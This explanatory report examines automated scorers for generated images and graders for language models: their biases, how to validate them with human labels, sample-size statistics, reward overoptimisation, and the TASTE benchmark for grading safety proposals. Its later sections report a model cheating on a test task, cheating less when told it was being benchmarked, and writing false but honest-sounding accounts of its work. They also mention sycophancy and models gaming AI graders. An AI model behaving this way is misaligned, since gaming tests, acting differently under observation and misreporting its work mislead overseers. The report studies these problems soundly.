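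Comparing a scorer with the model it started from, such as HPS v2.0 with CLIP, helps to isolate the effect of the later training. On Cai and colleagues' images, CLIP had a gender gap of −0.07, slightly in favour of women, while HPS v2.0 had a gap of +0.60 in favour of men. The preference for men must have come from the later training. Attractiveness follows a similar pattern. It was the attribute most strongly correlated with PickScore and HPS v2.1 scores, but was not among the top five for CLIP similarity.

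*Position* found the same kind of change in its test with prompts for unattractive images. CLIP and BLIP were right on 91.3% and 96.5% of pairs, so these backbones could evidently recognise what the prompts described, but HPS v2.1 was right on only 56.5% and HPSv3 on 38.1%. HPSv3 has a different backbone, so its result needs a comparison with Qwen2-VL before preference training.

The results for race are less consistent. On Cai and colleagues' images, CLIP slightly favoured White people, but HPS v2.0 scored White people lowest of seven ethnic groups and HPS v2.1 scored Latino people highest. Abdel Magid and colleagues, however, found that HPS ranks White people first. The two studies used different images and prompts, and possibly different versions of HPS. The racial ranking therefore depends at least partly on how people appear in a particular set of images, or on the version of the scorer.

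It is harder to separate raters' preferences from the mix of images they judged. Cai and colleagues examined pairs in which one image showed a man and the other a woman. Raters favoured men for 18 of 26 activities in HPD v2 and women for 11 of 18 in Pick-a-Pic. Neither count is strong evidence, because if raters had no overall preference, a split at least this uneven would still occur about 8% of the time for HPD v2 and 48% for Pick-a-Pic. White people accounted for 43% of the ethnic preferences in HPD v2 and 40% in Pick-a-Pic, but this partly reflects how often they appeared in the images.

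Cai and colleagues trained two scorers with the same images and backbone but different labels. The data was 2.94 million pairs of images showing a man and a woman doing the same activity, plus some ordinary preference data. In the pairs, one scorer's labels always favoured the man and the other's always favoured the woman. The resulting gender gaps were +1.53 and −0.74. Training the video generator on the first scorer raised the share of men from 90% to 98%, while training it on the second lowered the share to 65%. Labels alone can therefore create a large bias, but these labels were artificial and completely one-sided, so the experiment doesn't show how much bias real raters introduced.

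Mannering and colleagues' study of real photographs is direct evidence that raters are biased by attractiveness. There is no equivalent study for race. Researchers could have several groups of raters judge the same pairs of real photographs, matched for technical quality, and train one scorer on each group's choices, using the same backbone for all of them. Differences between the scorers would then come from the raters. Repeating the training with generated images of the same kinds of people would show what the images add. Using a different backbone would show what CLIP contributes.

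## How can a scorer be checked before its results are trusted?

A scorer's published accuracy may not hold for other images or purposes. Before relying on a scorer, a developer should compare its preferences with people's choices on a sample of the images it will score. A few hundred choices are enough to reveal a large bias and partly correct it, but telling two similar scorers apart takes thousands.

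Suppose a publisher is choosing between two generators, A and B, for book covers, and wants a scorer to do most of the comparing.

### Collecting the human choices

The publisher first has to decide what the raters should judge. *Dynamic Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance via Online Feedback* (2025) used a different question for each kind of prompt: overall preference for general prompts, legibility for prompts that asked for text, and the number of objects for prompts that specified a number. A book cover has to look good and show the right title, so the publisher should ask raters about each separately and check the scorer against both answers.

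Raters agree more when the questions and answer options are precise. Otani, Togashi and colleagues (2023), in *Toward Verifiable and Reproducible Human Evaluation for Text-to-Image Generation*, tested two questionnaires on 200 pictures, half of them generated and half real. The first asked how good each picture was and used the general labels of an ordinary five-point scale. The second asked whether the picture looked AI-generated and described each answer more precisely. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, agreement between raters was 0.18 with the first questionnaire and 0.39 with the second for fidelity, and 0.07 and 0.26 for the match with the caption.

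The prompts should come from the intended use, so the publisher's own cover briefs are better than a public benchmark. Developers who don't have such prompts can collect them. *T-DIG* (2026), which presents a method for making sets of images more varied, took 405 test requests from 58 people who had used its tool to make images until they were satisfied. A separate group rated the results, with the methods shown in random order.

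Raters shouldn't know which generator made which image, and they need to pay attention. In a second test by Otani and colleagues, crowdworkers screened only for age and experience gave Stable Diffusion's images an average of 3.81 out of 5 for fidelity, while three groups with stricter screening gave averages between 2.65 and 2.83. The loosely screened group also worked fastest and agreed least. *How Real Is Real?* (2024) criticises the resulting protocol for omitting attention checks, such as questions with an obvious answer. Unlike HPSv3's entry test, such checks select for care without also selecting for taste.

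The publisher should let raters declare ties, because frequent ties are themselves a result and forcing a choice turns many of them into random choices. *PreviewDiff* (2026) removed the option for its nine raters because they chose it so often when comparing style.

Several people should judge each pair, because a single vote can't show how contested the pair is. Their votes aren't independent, though. If neither generator is ahead overall and two people agree on a share *A* of pairs, then *k* votes on each of *n* pairs are worth about

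$$\frac{nk}{1 + (k-1)(2A-1)}$$

votes on separate pairs. With 65% agreement, three votes on each of 300 pairs are worth about 560 separate votes, not 900. For estimating a win rate, the publisher therefore gains more from extra pairs than from extra raters.

The best balance between the number of items and the number of ratings per item can differ when two models are tested against human responses. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found that fewer items with as many as 100 responses each can give more reproducible results for the same budget. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) also accounted for the same rater judging many items, which raised the best number of raters per item from 9 to 20 on a toxicity dataset. Three raters per pair is a reasonable minimum for the publisher, who mainly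 wants a win rate.

### Agreement first, accuracy second

Before looking at the scorer's accuracy, the publisher should calculate the human agreement rate on these pairs rather than rely on the dataset's average, which can be misleading. In the data that Wu and colleagues collected for HPS v2, average agreement was 78.1%, but it was only 65.2% on pairs comparing Stable Diffusion 1.4 with 2.0. If agreement is close to 50%, no scorer can do well, and the publisher might as well choose the cheaper generator.

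Overall accuracy can hide a serious weakness. If a scorer is right on 75% of pairs with short prompts and 55% of pairs with long prompts, its overall accuracy is 70% when three-quarters of the prompts are short. The publisher should therefore break the results down by style, prompt length and subject. However, splitting 300 pairs into 12 groups leaves 25 in each, with a sampling error of about ±20 points, and testing 20 groups at the 5% level would be expected to produce one "significant" difference by chance. Choosing three or four large groups in advance reduces both problems.

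A random sample can also miss rare flaws that the scorer overrates. If one image in 1,000 has such a flaw, there is a 55% chance that none of the 600 images in 300 pairs has it. The publisher should also inspect the images that the scorer rates furthest above the other candidates for the same prompt. If either generator was trained on the scorer, the inspection has to use images made after that training. Held-out scorers can supplement this inspection but not replace it.

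### How many pairs are enough?

The number of pairs needed depends on the size of the difference the publisher wants to detect. The usual standard is a 5% significance level and 80% power, which means the test gives a false positive 5% of the time when there is no difference and detects a real difference of the chosen size 80% of the time. With one vote per pair, distinguishing a 60% win rate from an even split takes about 190 pairs, and distinguishing a 55% win rate takes about 780.

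When a small study finds a statistically significant difference, its estimate of that difference tends to be too large. Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020) explain in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* that a small sample reaches significance mainly when chance has exaggerated the difference.

Comparing two scorers takes more pairs, because their accuracies are often close. If each scorer has its own independent sample, the number of pairs per scorer is

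$$n = (1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the accuracies. For 70% and 67%, this is 7.85 × 0.431 / 0.0009, or about 3,760 pairs each and 7,520 in total.

Running both scorers on the same pairs takes far fewer. Pairs that both get right, or both get wrong, carry no information about which is better. Only the share *d* on which they disagree matters, and the number of labelled pairs becomes

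$$n = (1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\frac{d - (p_1-p_2)^2}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

| Pairs on which the scorers agree | Labelled pairs needed |
| --- | --- |
| 57% (independent errors) | 3,760 |
| 68% | 2,780 |
| 80% | 1,740 |
| 90% | 860 |

Sharing the pairs halves the number of human labels, even when the errors are independent. The 68% row matches the agreement between PickScore and HPS v2 in Kim and Mills's test.

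*Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) applied the same approach to 40 comparisons between language models. The formula for separate samples required a median of 2.15 times as many items as the formula for shared items. Kotawala also warns about the common shortcut of multiplying a calculator's sample size for one group by one minus the correlation between the two models' results. For accuracies of 65% and 60% and a correlation of 0.3, this shortcut gives 515 items with three of the five tools and formulas tested, about half the correct 1,028.

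The calculation also works in reverse, to find the smallest difference a test could reliably detect. In an example from *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026), two methods disagreed on 35 of 200 questions, so the test had 80% power only for gaps of at least 8.3 points. A test set of 500 pairs, the size of Pick-a-Pic's, could reliably detect a gap of about 7 points between scorers that agree 68% of the time. Finding "no significant difference" on such a set is weak evidence that two scorers are equally good.

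### Correcting many scores with a few labels

The publisher may have thousands of prompts but only enough money for 300 labelled pairs. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed a method for this situation. Let *f* be the scorer's choice in a pair and *Y* the person's choice, with 1 for generator A and 0 for generator B. With *N* unlabelled pairs and *n* labelled ones, the estimate of A's win rate is

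$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} f(\tilde{X}_j) \;-\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(f(X_i) - Y_i\big)$$

The corrected estimate of A's win rate is the rate the scorer predicts on the unlabelled pairs minus the amount by which it overstates A's win rate on the labelled pairs. Suppose the scorer predicts 62% on 5,000 unlabelled pairs. On the 300 labelled pairs it predicts 63%, but people choose A only 56% of the time. The scorer overstates A's win rate by 7 points, so the corrected estimate is 62% minus 7 points, or 55%.

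The 95% error bar is

$$\pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2_{f-Y}}{n} + \frac{\sigma^2_f}{N}}$$

where the two σ² are the variances of the scorer's error and of its choices. If the scorer matches people on 70% of the labelled pairs, *f* − *Y* is nonzero on the other 30% and has a variance of 0.30 − 0.07², or 0.295. The error bar is then ±6.3 points. The 300 human labels on their own would give 56% ± 5.6, so the scorer has made the estimate less precise.

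*PPI++* (2023) fixes this problem by giving the scorer a weight λ, which depends on how well it predicts the labels:

$$\hat{\theta}_\lambda = \bar{Y} + \lambda\,(\bar{f}_N - \bar{f}_n)$$

The bars denote averages over the human labels, the unlabelled pairs and the labelled pairs. In the example, the best weight is about 0.37, so the estimate is 56% + 0.37 × (62% − 63%), or about 55.6%.

| Method | A's win rate (%) | 95% error bar (points) |
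| --- | --- | --- |
| Scorer alone, 5,000 pairs | 62.0 | ±1.3 |
| Human labels alone, 300 pairs | 56.0 | ±5.6 |
| Plain correction | 55.0 | ±6.3 |
| Weighted correction | 55.6 | ±5.2 |

Using the scorer alone gives by far the smallest error bar, but that error bar leaves out the scorer's bias. In *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026) compared machine translation systems with an automatic judge and found that its nominal 95% intervals, which ignored this bias, contained the true difference only about 30% of the time. A weighted correction with human scores brought coverage close to 95%. They also found that the standard significance test can give too many false positives with few labels, and that a permutation test is safer.

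A scorer this inaccurate saves only a modest number of labels. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (Chen, Guo and Li, 2026) shows that when unlabelled data is plentiful, the share of labels saved roughly equals the squared correlation between predictions and labels. In the example this is 0.15, so the 300 labels are about as informative as 350 labels used without the scorer. With 85% accuracy, the squared correlation would be 0.49, saving nearly half the labels. Using the scorer's predicted probabilities instead of its yes-or-no choices might also help, because probabilities distinguish narrow leads from clear ones.

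The correction assumes that the labelled pairs are a random sample from the same pool as the unlabelled ones, and that the scorer wasn't trained on them. Suppose the publisher labels only covers with portraits, which make up 20% of the pool. The scorer overstates A's win rate by 7 points on portraits but understates it by 3 points on everything else. Its estimate for the whole pool is therefore 1 point too low, so the right answer is 63%, but the plain correction still gives 55%.

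### Eight raters and 30 prompts

Some current papers base important conclusions on much smaller human evaluations. In *Designing Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with their own method and two others, GRPO-Guard and DiffusionNFT. Eight people judged images from 30 prompts on visual quality, fit to the prompt and aesthetic preference, without knowing which method had made each image. The new method received 51.4% of the preferences, GRPO-Guard 29.4% and DiffusionNFT 19.2%. The researchers take this as a sign that their method's higher rewards "do not merely reflect numerical over-optimization".

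The description of the panel doesn't include the number of judgements, an error bar or an agreement rate. The percentages are consistent with 720 judgements, one from each person for each prompt and quality, but also with other totals. The new method leads GRPO-Guard by 22 points. If there were 720 independent judgements, the error on that lead would be ±6 points. If all the judgements for a prompt always agreed, there would in effect be only 30 independent judgements, and the error would be ±31 points. The true error is somewhere between the two, so the lead could be due to chance.

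A larger panel wouldn't fix a comparison that leaves out the original generator, as the HPSv3++ user study did. To test for over-optimisation, that study's panel would have needed to see images from before training or from an earlier stage of it.

By contrast, PickScore results in the same paper varied little between training runs. Over three runs, the new method averaged 23.56 and DiffusionNFT 23.22, with standard deviations below 0.02. A lucky training run therefore doesn't explain the higher PickScore, but the scorer's ratings of the images could still be wrong.

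Other papers use more thorough human evaluations. *Alchemist* (2025), which presents a dataset for refining generators, had three trained assessors judge each pair of images on four qualities, took the majority verdict and ran a significance test for each quality. *Dynamic Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance via Online Feedback* used 60 raters and counted ties.

### What a paper should report

Missing details are an old problem. Otani and colleagues surveyed 37 text-to-image papers, most of them from before 2023. Only 20 included a human evaluation, four of those gave the number of ratings per image, and none reported agreement between raters. A paper that relies on a scorer should give at least:

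- the question and instructions that raters saw, and the source of the prompts
- the numbers of prompts, raters and votes, with how the researchers recruited, screened and paid the raters
- the human agreement rate and the scorer's accuracy on the same pairs
- how it counted ties, and whether its percentages refer to votes or to majorities, which exaggerate a lead
- what its error bars cover, since PickScore's, for example, reflect only retraining
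- the scorer's version, and whether the scorer played any part in training or selection
- a comparison with the original generator as well as with rival methods

Card and colleagues also recommend planning the analysis before collecting ratings, and publishing the anonymised ratings and the code afterwards. Other researchers can then use the individual ratings to calculate the agreement rate and error bars, or to test a newer scorer on the same pairs.

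## What does this record suggest about automated graders for language models?

Automated graders for language models have many of the same faults as image scorers. Different reward models share errors, and a language model trained against a reward model for too long gets worse while its score rises. The similarity is weakest where a program can check the text, as with code or a mathematical proof, and strongest for work that only experts can assess. In a 2026 test on proposals for AI safety research, the best model agreed with the experts' choice on 60% of pairs.

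### The same loss and the same kinds of judge

Language models learn from human preferences in much the same way as image generators. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual procedure: people pick the better of two answers to the same prompt, and a reward model, a language model adapted to output a single number, learns from these choices with the Bradley–Terry loss used for ImageReward. Reinforcement learning then trains another language model to write answers that score highly, usually with a KL penalty.

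The image field took much of this from earlier work on text. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), annotators ranked four to nine answers to each prompt, the same range ImageReward later used. The annotators agreed with each other about 73% of the time. The reward models predicted the choices of annotators outside the training group 69.6% of the time, so they came about as close to the human agreement rate as the best image scorers of 2023 did.

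Developers also use general language models as judges, giving them two answers and asking which is better. Some judges follow written principles, as in Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022), where a model chose the answer that better fitted a stated principle, and its choices were then used to train a reward model. Such judges resemble the multimodal judges that compare images using a rubric.

A newer use of automated graders is to assess AI safety research. If AI systems do much of this research, they will produce more proposals than experienced researchers can read, and an automated grader could be used to choose which ones to pursue.

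### Reward models share errors

Christian and colleagues compared ten open reward models, nine of them from the top twenty of a public leaderboard. They used each model to score every token in its vocabulary as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Two models from the same developer ranked the tokens quite differently. One scored "LOVE" highest and gave its lowest scores mostly to slurs and words for violence. The other scored "freedom" highest, and most of its lowest-scoring tokens were fragments of computer code.

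The human rankings used for comparison came from EloEverything, a website where visitors see two things, people or concepts and choose which one they rank higher. About 12,500 users had made 1.8 million comparisons of some 7,500 items. The reward models scored the same items as answers to a question about the greatest thing, person or concept.

Christian and colleagues measured agreement with Kendall's tau, the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. If there are no ties, a tau of *t* means the rankings agree on (1 + *t*)/2 of all pairs.

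| Rankings compared | Average tau | Pairs in the same order |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two reward models | 0.55 | 77.5% |
| A reward model and people | 0.29 | 64.5% |

The agreement rates imply that two of the reward models both contradict the human order on about 24% of pairs, compared with about 13% if their errors were independent. A developer who checks one reward model against another would miss these shared errors, just as a held-out image scorer can miss errors it shares with the training scorer.

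Some of the apparent errors may come from differences between the tasks. Website visitors ranked pictures by personal preference, while the reward models rated text as an answer to a question. People ranked "Universe" first and the reward models placed it 320th on average, but this gap is probably not a mistake about human values. The experiment also used words and concepts instead of ordinary chatbot answers, so the 0.29 figure doesn't show how accurate the reward models are in normal use.

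The results are more worrying for the items people ranked lowest. The average tau between reward models and people was only 0.08 within the bottom 100, compared with 0.19 within the top 100. Most reward models placed "The Holocaust", which people ranked last, substantially higher. A reward model that ranks good answers more accurately than bad ones may be more useful for making a chatbot helpful than for preventing its worst answers.

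Reward models also seem to inherit preferences from the language models they started from. Christian and colleagues found that sharing a base model had a small effect on how similarly the ten reward models ranked responses, beyond the effect of leaderboard position. Most of the ten also favoured common words. Image scorers that share a backbone may likewise inherit preferences from it.

### Scores that rise after quality has peaked

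Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how far a language model can be optimised against a reward model before its answers get worse. Human ratings would have cost too much, so they used a large reward model instead. They trained smaller reward models on its labels, optimised a language model against the smaller ones, and checked the answers with the large one.

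They measured the distance *d* from the original language model as the square root of the KL divergence. Two simple curves fitted the large reward model's scores, relative to the starting point:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

Here α sets the initial gain from optimisation, and β sets how quickly errors offset that gain. Both values depend on the small reward model, and larger reward models did better. The best-of-*N* curve peaks at *d* = α/(2β) and then falls.

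If α is 1 and β is 0.2, the gain peaks at 1.25 when *d* = 2.5. Best-of-*N* selection has a KL divergence of about ln *N* − (*N* − 1)/*N*, so choosing from 100 answers gives *d* = 1.9 and a gain of 1.18, or 94% of the maximum. Reaching the peak takes about 1,400 answers, and choosing from more makes the result worse. On these assumptions, light selection is therefore fairly safe, as it was with PickScore and 100 images.

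Gao, Schulman and Hilton also tried a KL penalty during reinforcement learning. It raised the small reward model's score at a given KL distance but didn't measurably improve the large one's, so it worked much like stopping early. Liang and colleagues found something similar with image generators, although other image studies found larger benefits. The main weakness of the 2022 experiment is that the large reward model was itself a scorer. The curves show how one scorer's errors grow as measured by another, and people might have disagreed with both.

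Current language models use tools and write programs, so they can also exploit a grader by cheating on the task. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) tested Anthropic's Fable 5.2 in an environment designed to tempt models to take a shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34% of runs. When the prompt began with a line describing the environment as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the same line lowered the rate only from 57% to 53%.

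If a language model behaves differently when a prompt mentions a test of its conduct, its score in a recognisable test can be a poor guide to its behaviour elsewhere. Image generators have no way to change their behaviour like this. The result comes from one environment and a few days of work, and peralice calls it very tentative.

The AI commentator Mowshowitz complains in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026) that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at producing what an AI grader would rate highly, which may not be what the user wanted. This is one user's impression, and it doesn't show that training on AI graders caused the behaviour.

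### Benchmark accuracy and usefulness in training

Training with a more accurate reward model doesn't necessarily produce a better language model. *RewardBench 2* (2025) scored reward models on a benchmark and used them for best-of-*N* selection and for training with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common form of reinforcement learning. The table shows six reward models built on the same family of language models as the one being trained. The last two columns are average scores on other tests.

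| Reward model's benchmark score | After PPO training | With best-of-*N* selection |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 68.7 | 59.8 | 52.4 |
| 67.9 | 60.4 | 53.8 |
| 64.8 | 59.9 | 51.7 |
| 60.0 | 59.5 | 53.6 |
| 60.0 | 60.1 | 52.2 |
| 59.9 | 59.6 | 51.2 |

The six reward models' benchmark scores differ by almost nine points, but the results after PPO differ by less than one. One reward model that scored 60.0 on the benchmark produced a better language model than the one that scored 68.7. The six were made in similar ways, so the relationship between benchmark scores and PPO results could be stronger across a wider range of quality.

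Other reward models in the study did well on the benchmark and in best-of-*N* selection but lagged in PPO. They were either built on a different language model from the one being trained or had learned from different kinds of prompts. As with image generators, training may have led to answers unlike those the reward model had learned from. A grader's success at selecting answers therefore doesn't guarantee that it will work well in training.

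Gains from best-of-*N* selection are easier to predict. *RM-Bench* (2024) found that reward models with higher benchmark scores gave larger gains on code and mathematics problems. A program can check the answers to these problems, so the result may not carry over to advice or essays.

### Whose judgements, and what they reward

Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors as annotators for an early and influential language model, and the group resembled the annotators for HPS v2. Three-quarters of those who answered a survey were under 35, and most came from the United States or Southeast Asia. The researchers' instructions also shaped the labels, as the annotation guides did for images.

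Christian and colleagues found signs of bias against certain groups in the finished reward models. People ranked "Black people" about 200th of roughly 7,500 items on EloEverything, while the reward models placed it around 6,600th on average. The researchers suspect the bias comes from training meant to make chatbots harmless. If words for a group appear mostly in hateful answers that annotators rejected, a reward model can learn to penalise the words themselves.

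The racial bias in HPS and ImageReward may have a similar cause. In both cases, researchers have yet to separate the effect of the raters' own views from the effect of the examples they judged. For text, they could do this by training a second reward model on the same preferences with the group names swapped at random.

Raters can also reward qualities that make an answer look better than it is. Singhal, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, found that a reward based only on length reproduced most of the improvement from training on human preferences. Long answers may often be more helpful, so raters aren't always wrong to prefer them. But a language model can add length much more easily than useful content. The nearest parallel in images is vivid colour, which people like up to a point but generators overuse.

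Flattery is harder to compare with anything in an image, because an image may please the person who requested it but can't express agreement with their beliefs. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) found that both people and reward models sometimes preferred a well-written answer that agreed with the user's mistaken belief to a correct one.

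### Grading proposals for safety research

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can choose between proposals for AI safety research. This matters for plans to automate the research, because a poor choice of project can waste months of work. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in response to 45 questions, such as how to anticipate attacks that existing safety tests don't cover. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5 and stated their confidence. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

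Two researchers' initial scores agreed on which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time, which made them close to useless as a standard. After discussion, agreement was 49% over all judgements but 68% when the researcher had reported strong confidence. Baig and colleagues therefore kept only judgements made after discussion and with strong confidence, where one researcher had scored the two proposals at least two points apart. They also limited each proposal to ten pairs. They estimate that other researchers would agree with the label on 77% of the remaining 92 pairs.

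The table shows the percentage of each model's choices that matched the researchers'. Fable 5 scored highest of the 19 models, at 60%, and the lowest score was about 41%. The models saw the same written rubric as the researchers, and each score is an average over showing the proposals in both orders. Baig and colleagues also tried other instructions on five of the models.

| Model | No guidance | Rubric | Examples of researchers' choices | Rubric and examples |
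| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fable 5 | 46 | 60 | 54 | 59 |
| Opus 5 | 46 | 51 | 35 | 41 |
| Opus 4.8 | 40 | 55 | 49 | 53 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 46 | 48 | 53 | 54 |
| Kimi K3 | 58 | 59 | 65 | 66 |

The rubric helped Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 considerably. Examples sharply raised judges' accuracy in the image study, but here their effects were mixed. The models' written justifications suggest that this is because models with examples often relied on simple rules, such as which techniques a particular researcher seemed to like.

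### What 92 pairs can show

If the 92 pairs were independent, the 95% sampling error on a score of 60% would be

$$\pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.6 \times 0.4}{92}} \approx \pm 10 \text{ points}$$

so Fable 5's true accuracy could be anywhere from 50% to 70%. The human estimate comes from 85 pairs and has an error of about ±9 points. Treating the two as separate samples, the human lead of 17 points has an error of about ±13, which leaves it just clear of zero.

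But the pairs aren't independent, because they use only 50 proposals. If a model misjudges one proposal, it may get up to ten pairs wrong. Fifty proposals can form at most 25 pairs with no proposal in common. With 25 independent pairs, the margin of error on Fable 5's score would be ±19 points. The actual margin is probably between ±10 and ±19. At ±19, even the human lead could be due to chance.

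Fable 5 was also the best of 19 models, and if all 19 had guessed independently, there would be about a 38% chance that at least one scored above the range expected from guessing. Its score rose from 48% to 60% when it was allowed more reasoning, and from 46% to 58% when it rated proposals one at a time. This makes pure luck less likely, but both tests use the same pairs, and no other model improved in both.

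The lowest score, about 41%, is also compatible with guessing. With 92 independent pairs, a low score would have to fall below about 40% to make guessing an unlikely explanation. A judge that scored below that level would be responding to real features of the proposals but preferring those the researchers disliked.

The post announcing *TASTE* reports that Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. If its overall score was 60%, it was right on only about four of the 18 pairs whose proposals answered the same question. Baig and colleagues found that models put too much weight on how well a proposal answered the question, despite instructions in the rubric not to. When the researchers hid the question, accuracy on these 18 pairs rose by 17 points, or about three pairs.

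A laboratory using the grader for best-of-*N* selection would be choosing among proposals written for the same question, and the grader was right on only four of 18 such pairs. Eighteen pairs are too few for a firm conclusion, but if that rate held, the grader would do worse than choosing at random, even though its overall accuracy is above 50%. Image judges are also less accurate on pairs from the same generator, but they still do much better than chance.

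A commenter on the post objected that the human figure reflects discussion between researchers, which the models didn't have. The reply conceded that a fairer conclusion might be that models do worse than pairs of researchers after discussion, but defended the comparison on the grounds that extra reasoning should help a capable model more than imitating such a discussion would. The researchers initially agreed with each other about 53% of the time, so the study doesn't show that a model is worse than one researcher making a quick judgement alone.

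The 77% figure also comes from pairs selected for a clear preference. People would probably be less accurate on ordinary pairs of proposals, and perhaps models would be too. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,099 machine-learning proposals reconstructed from conference submissions and labeled with reviewers' soundness scores. It could give more precise results, because with that many independent items the sampling error near 50% would be only about ±3 points.

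### Where text is easier to grade

Many text answers are right or wrong regardless of anyone's preference. A program either passes its tests or fails them, a proof checker can verify each step of a formal proof, and a reader can compare a quotation with its source. *Astra Held Its Ground (Truth)* (Tabarrok, 2026) describes 50 unpublished physics problems with verifiable answers. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, working with tools, solved 98% of them. A grader only has to compare each solution with the known answer, so a fluent but wrong solution earns no credit.

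There is no similar test for whether a picture is beautiful. Automated image checks measure narrower properties, such as the number of objects or the spelling of a sign, and generators trained on them have produced images that are poor in other ways. Language models trained on automated checks can have the same problem. A program that passes every test may still be hard to maintain, and a correct proof may not be useful.

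A language-model judge can also explain its verdict, while a reward model or an image scorer returns only a number. In TASTE, the written justifications helped reveal that models were relying too much on the question. But a judge's stated reason may not be the real cause of its choice, so hiding the question was the better test of that reliance. Some image judges also reason before giving a verdict.

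### Where text is harder to grade

Most people notice a duplicated limb as soon as they look for it, even when a scorer fails to detect it, but an expert can miss a mistaken assumption in a long argument. Baig and colleagues studied recordings of researchers discussing their disagreements over proposals. They attributed 17% of the disagreements to one person having misread the text and another 9% to one person not knowing about earlier work.

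A model's description of its own work can also be false. An automated grader correctly marked runs by Fable 5.2 as cheating, because the code used different numbers from those the model had reported, and the difference mattered. When peralice skimmed the runs, the grader at first seemed wrong because the model's accounts of its solutions sounded honest. A rater who had seen only the model's description would have rewarded a false account.

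The standard of success also differs. If most people prefer one book cover, that is close to what the publisher wants to know. A researcher's preference for a proposal is a prediction that the work will be important and feasible, and it can be wrong. TASTE measures agreement with these predictions, so a model with better judgement than the researchers could still get a low score. Some of the disagreement should be possible to settle, since 23% of the cases that Baig and colleagues studied came from different expectations about facts, such as whether a technique would generalise. Another 21% came from weighing importance, novelty and the chance of success differently.

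### Will more capable models be better graders?

The optimistic view is that grading improves along with general ability. Image judges give it some support, since the best models of 2026 were right on about 75% of difficult pairs, compared with 60% for GPT-4o. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) adds evidence from AI research. It measured how well models choose and interpret experiments on eight research problems, while a separate coding model carried out the work. The best human expert needed an estimated 2.3 times as much computation as Anthropic's Opus 5.5 to reach the same score (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37).

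That result suggests that models can learn good research judgement when they can see how experiments turn out. It doesn't show that they can recognise a good proposal in advance or choose a problem worth studying, because Sherburn chose the problems and gave each a measurable score. The rate of improvement also depends on the measure. Efficiency relative to experts has doubled about every three months since December 2025, but final performance has doubled only about every 14.6 months.

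Baig and colleagues think future models could close the gap on TASTE, and Fable 5's score of 69% on proposals for different questions is some reason for hope. A commenter on the benchmark wrote that skill in research with measurable outcomes may or may not carry over to research without them. TASTE is also so small that training or selecting models on it would risk fitting them to the preferences of ten researchers.

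The pessimistic view is that greater ability helps the model being graded as much as the grader. A more capable model can write more persuasive mistakes and find more ways around a test. If the two models come from the same base model, they may also share blind spots, and the grader could then approve the mistakes it most needed to catch. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that none of six recent models met the research group Epoch AI's standard for its own employees, even though two of them lead its index of general capabilities. A high general score therefore doesn't guarantee good professional work, and it may not guarantee good grading either.

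The evidence so far favours the optimistic view for tasks with measurable outcomes. For safety research without such outcomes, TASTE shows no reliable improvement from one generation of models to the next. For example, Opus 5 did no better than Opus 4.8. A more direct test would have models and researchers rank the same proposals, carry out a random sample of them, and compare both rankings with the results. This wouldn't require assuming that the researchers were right, but it would take months and cover only questions that experiments can answer.
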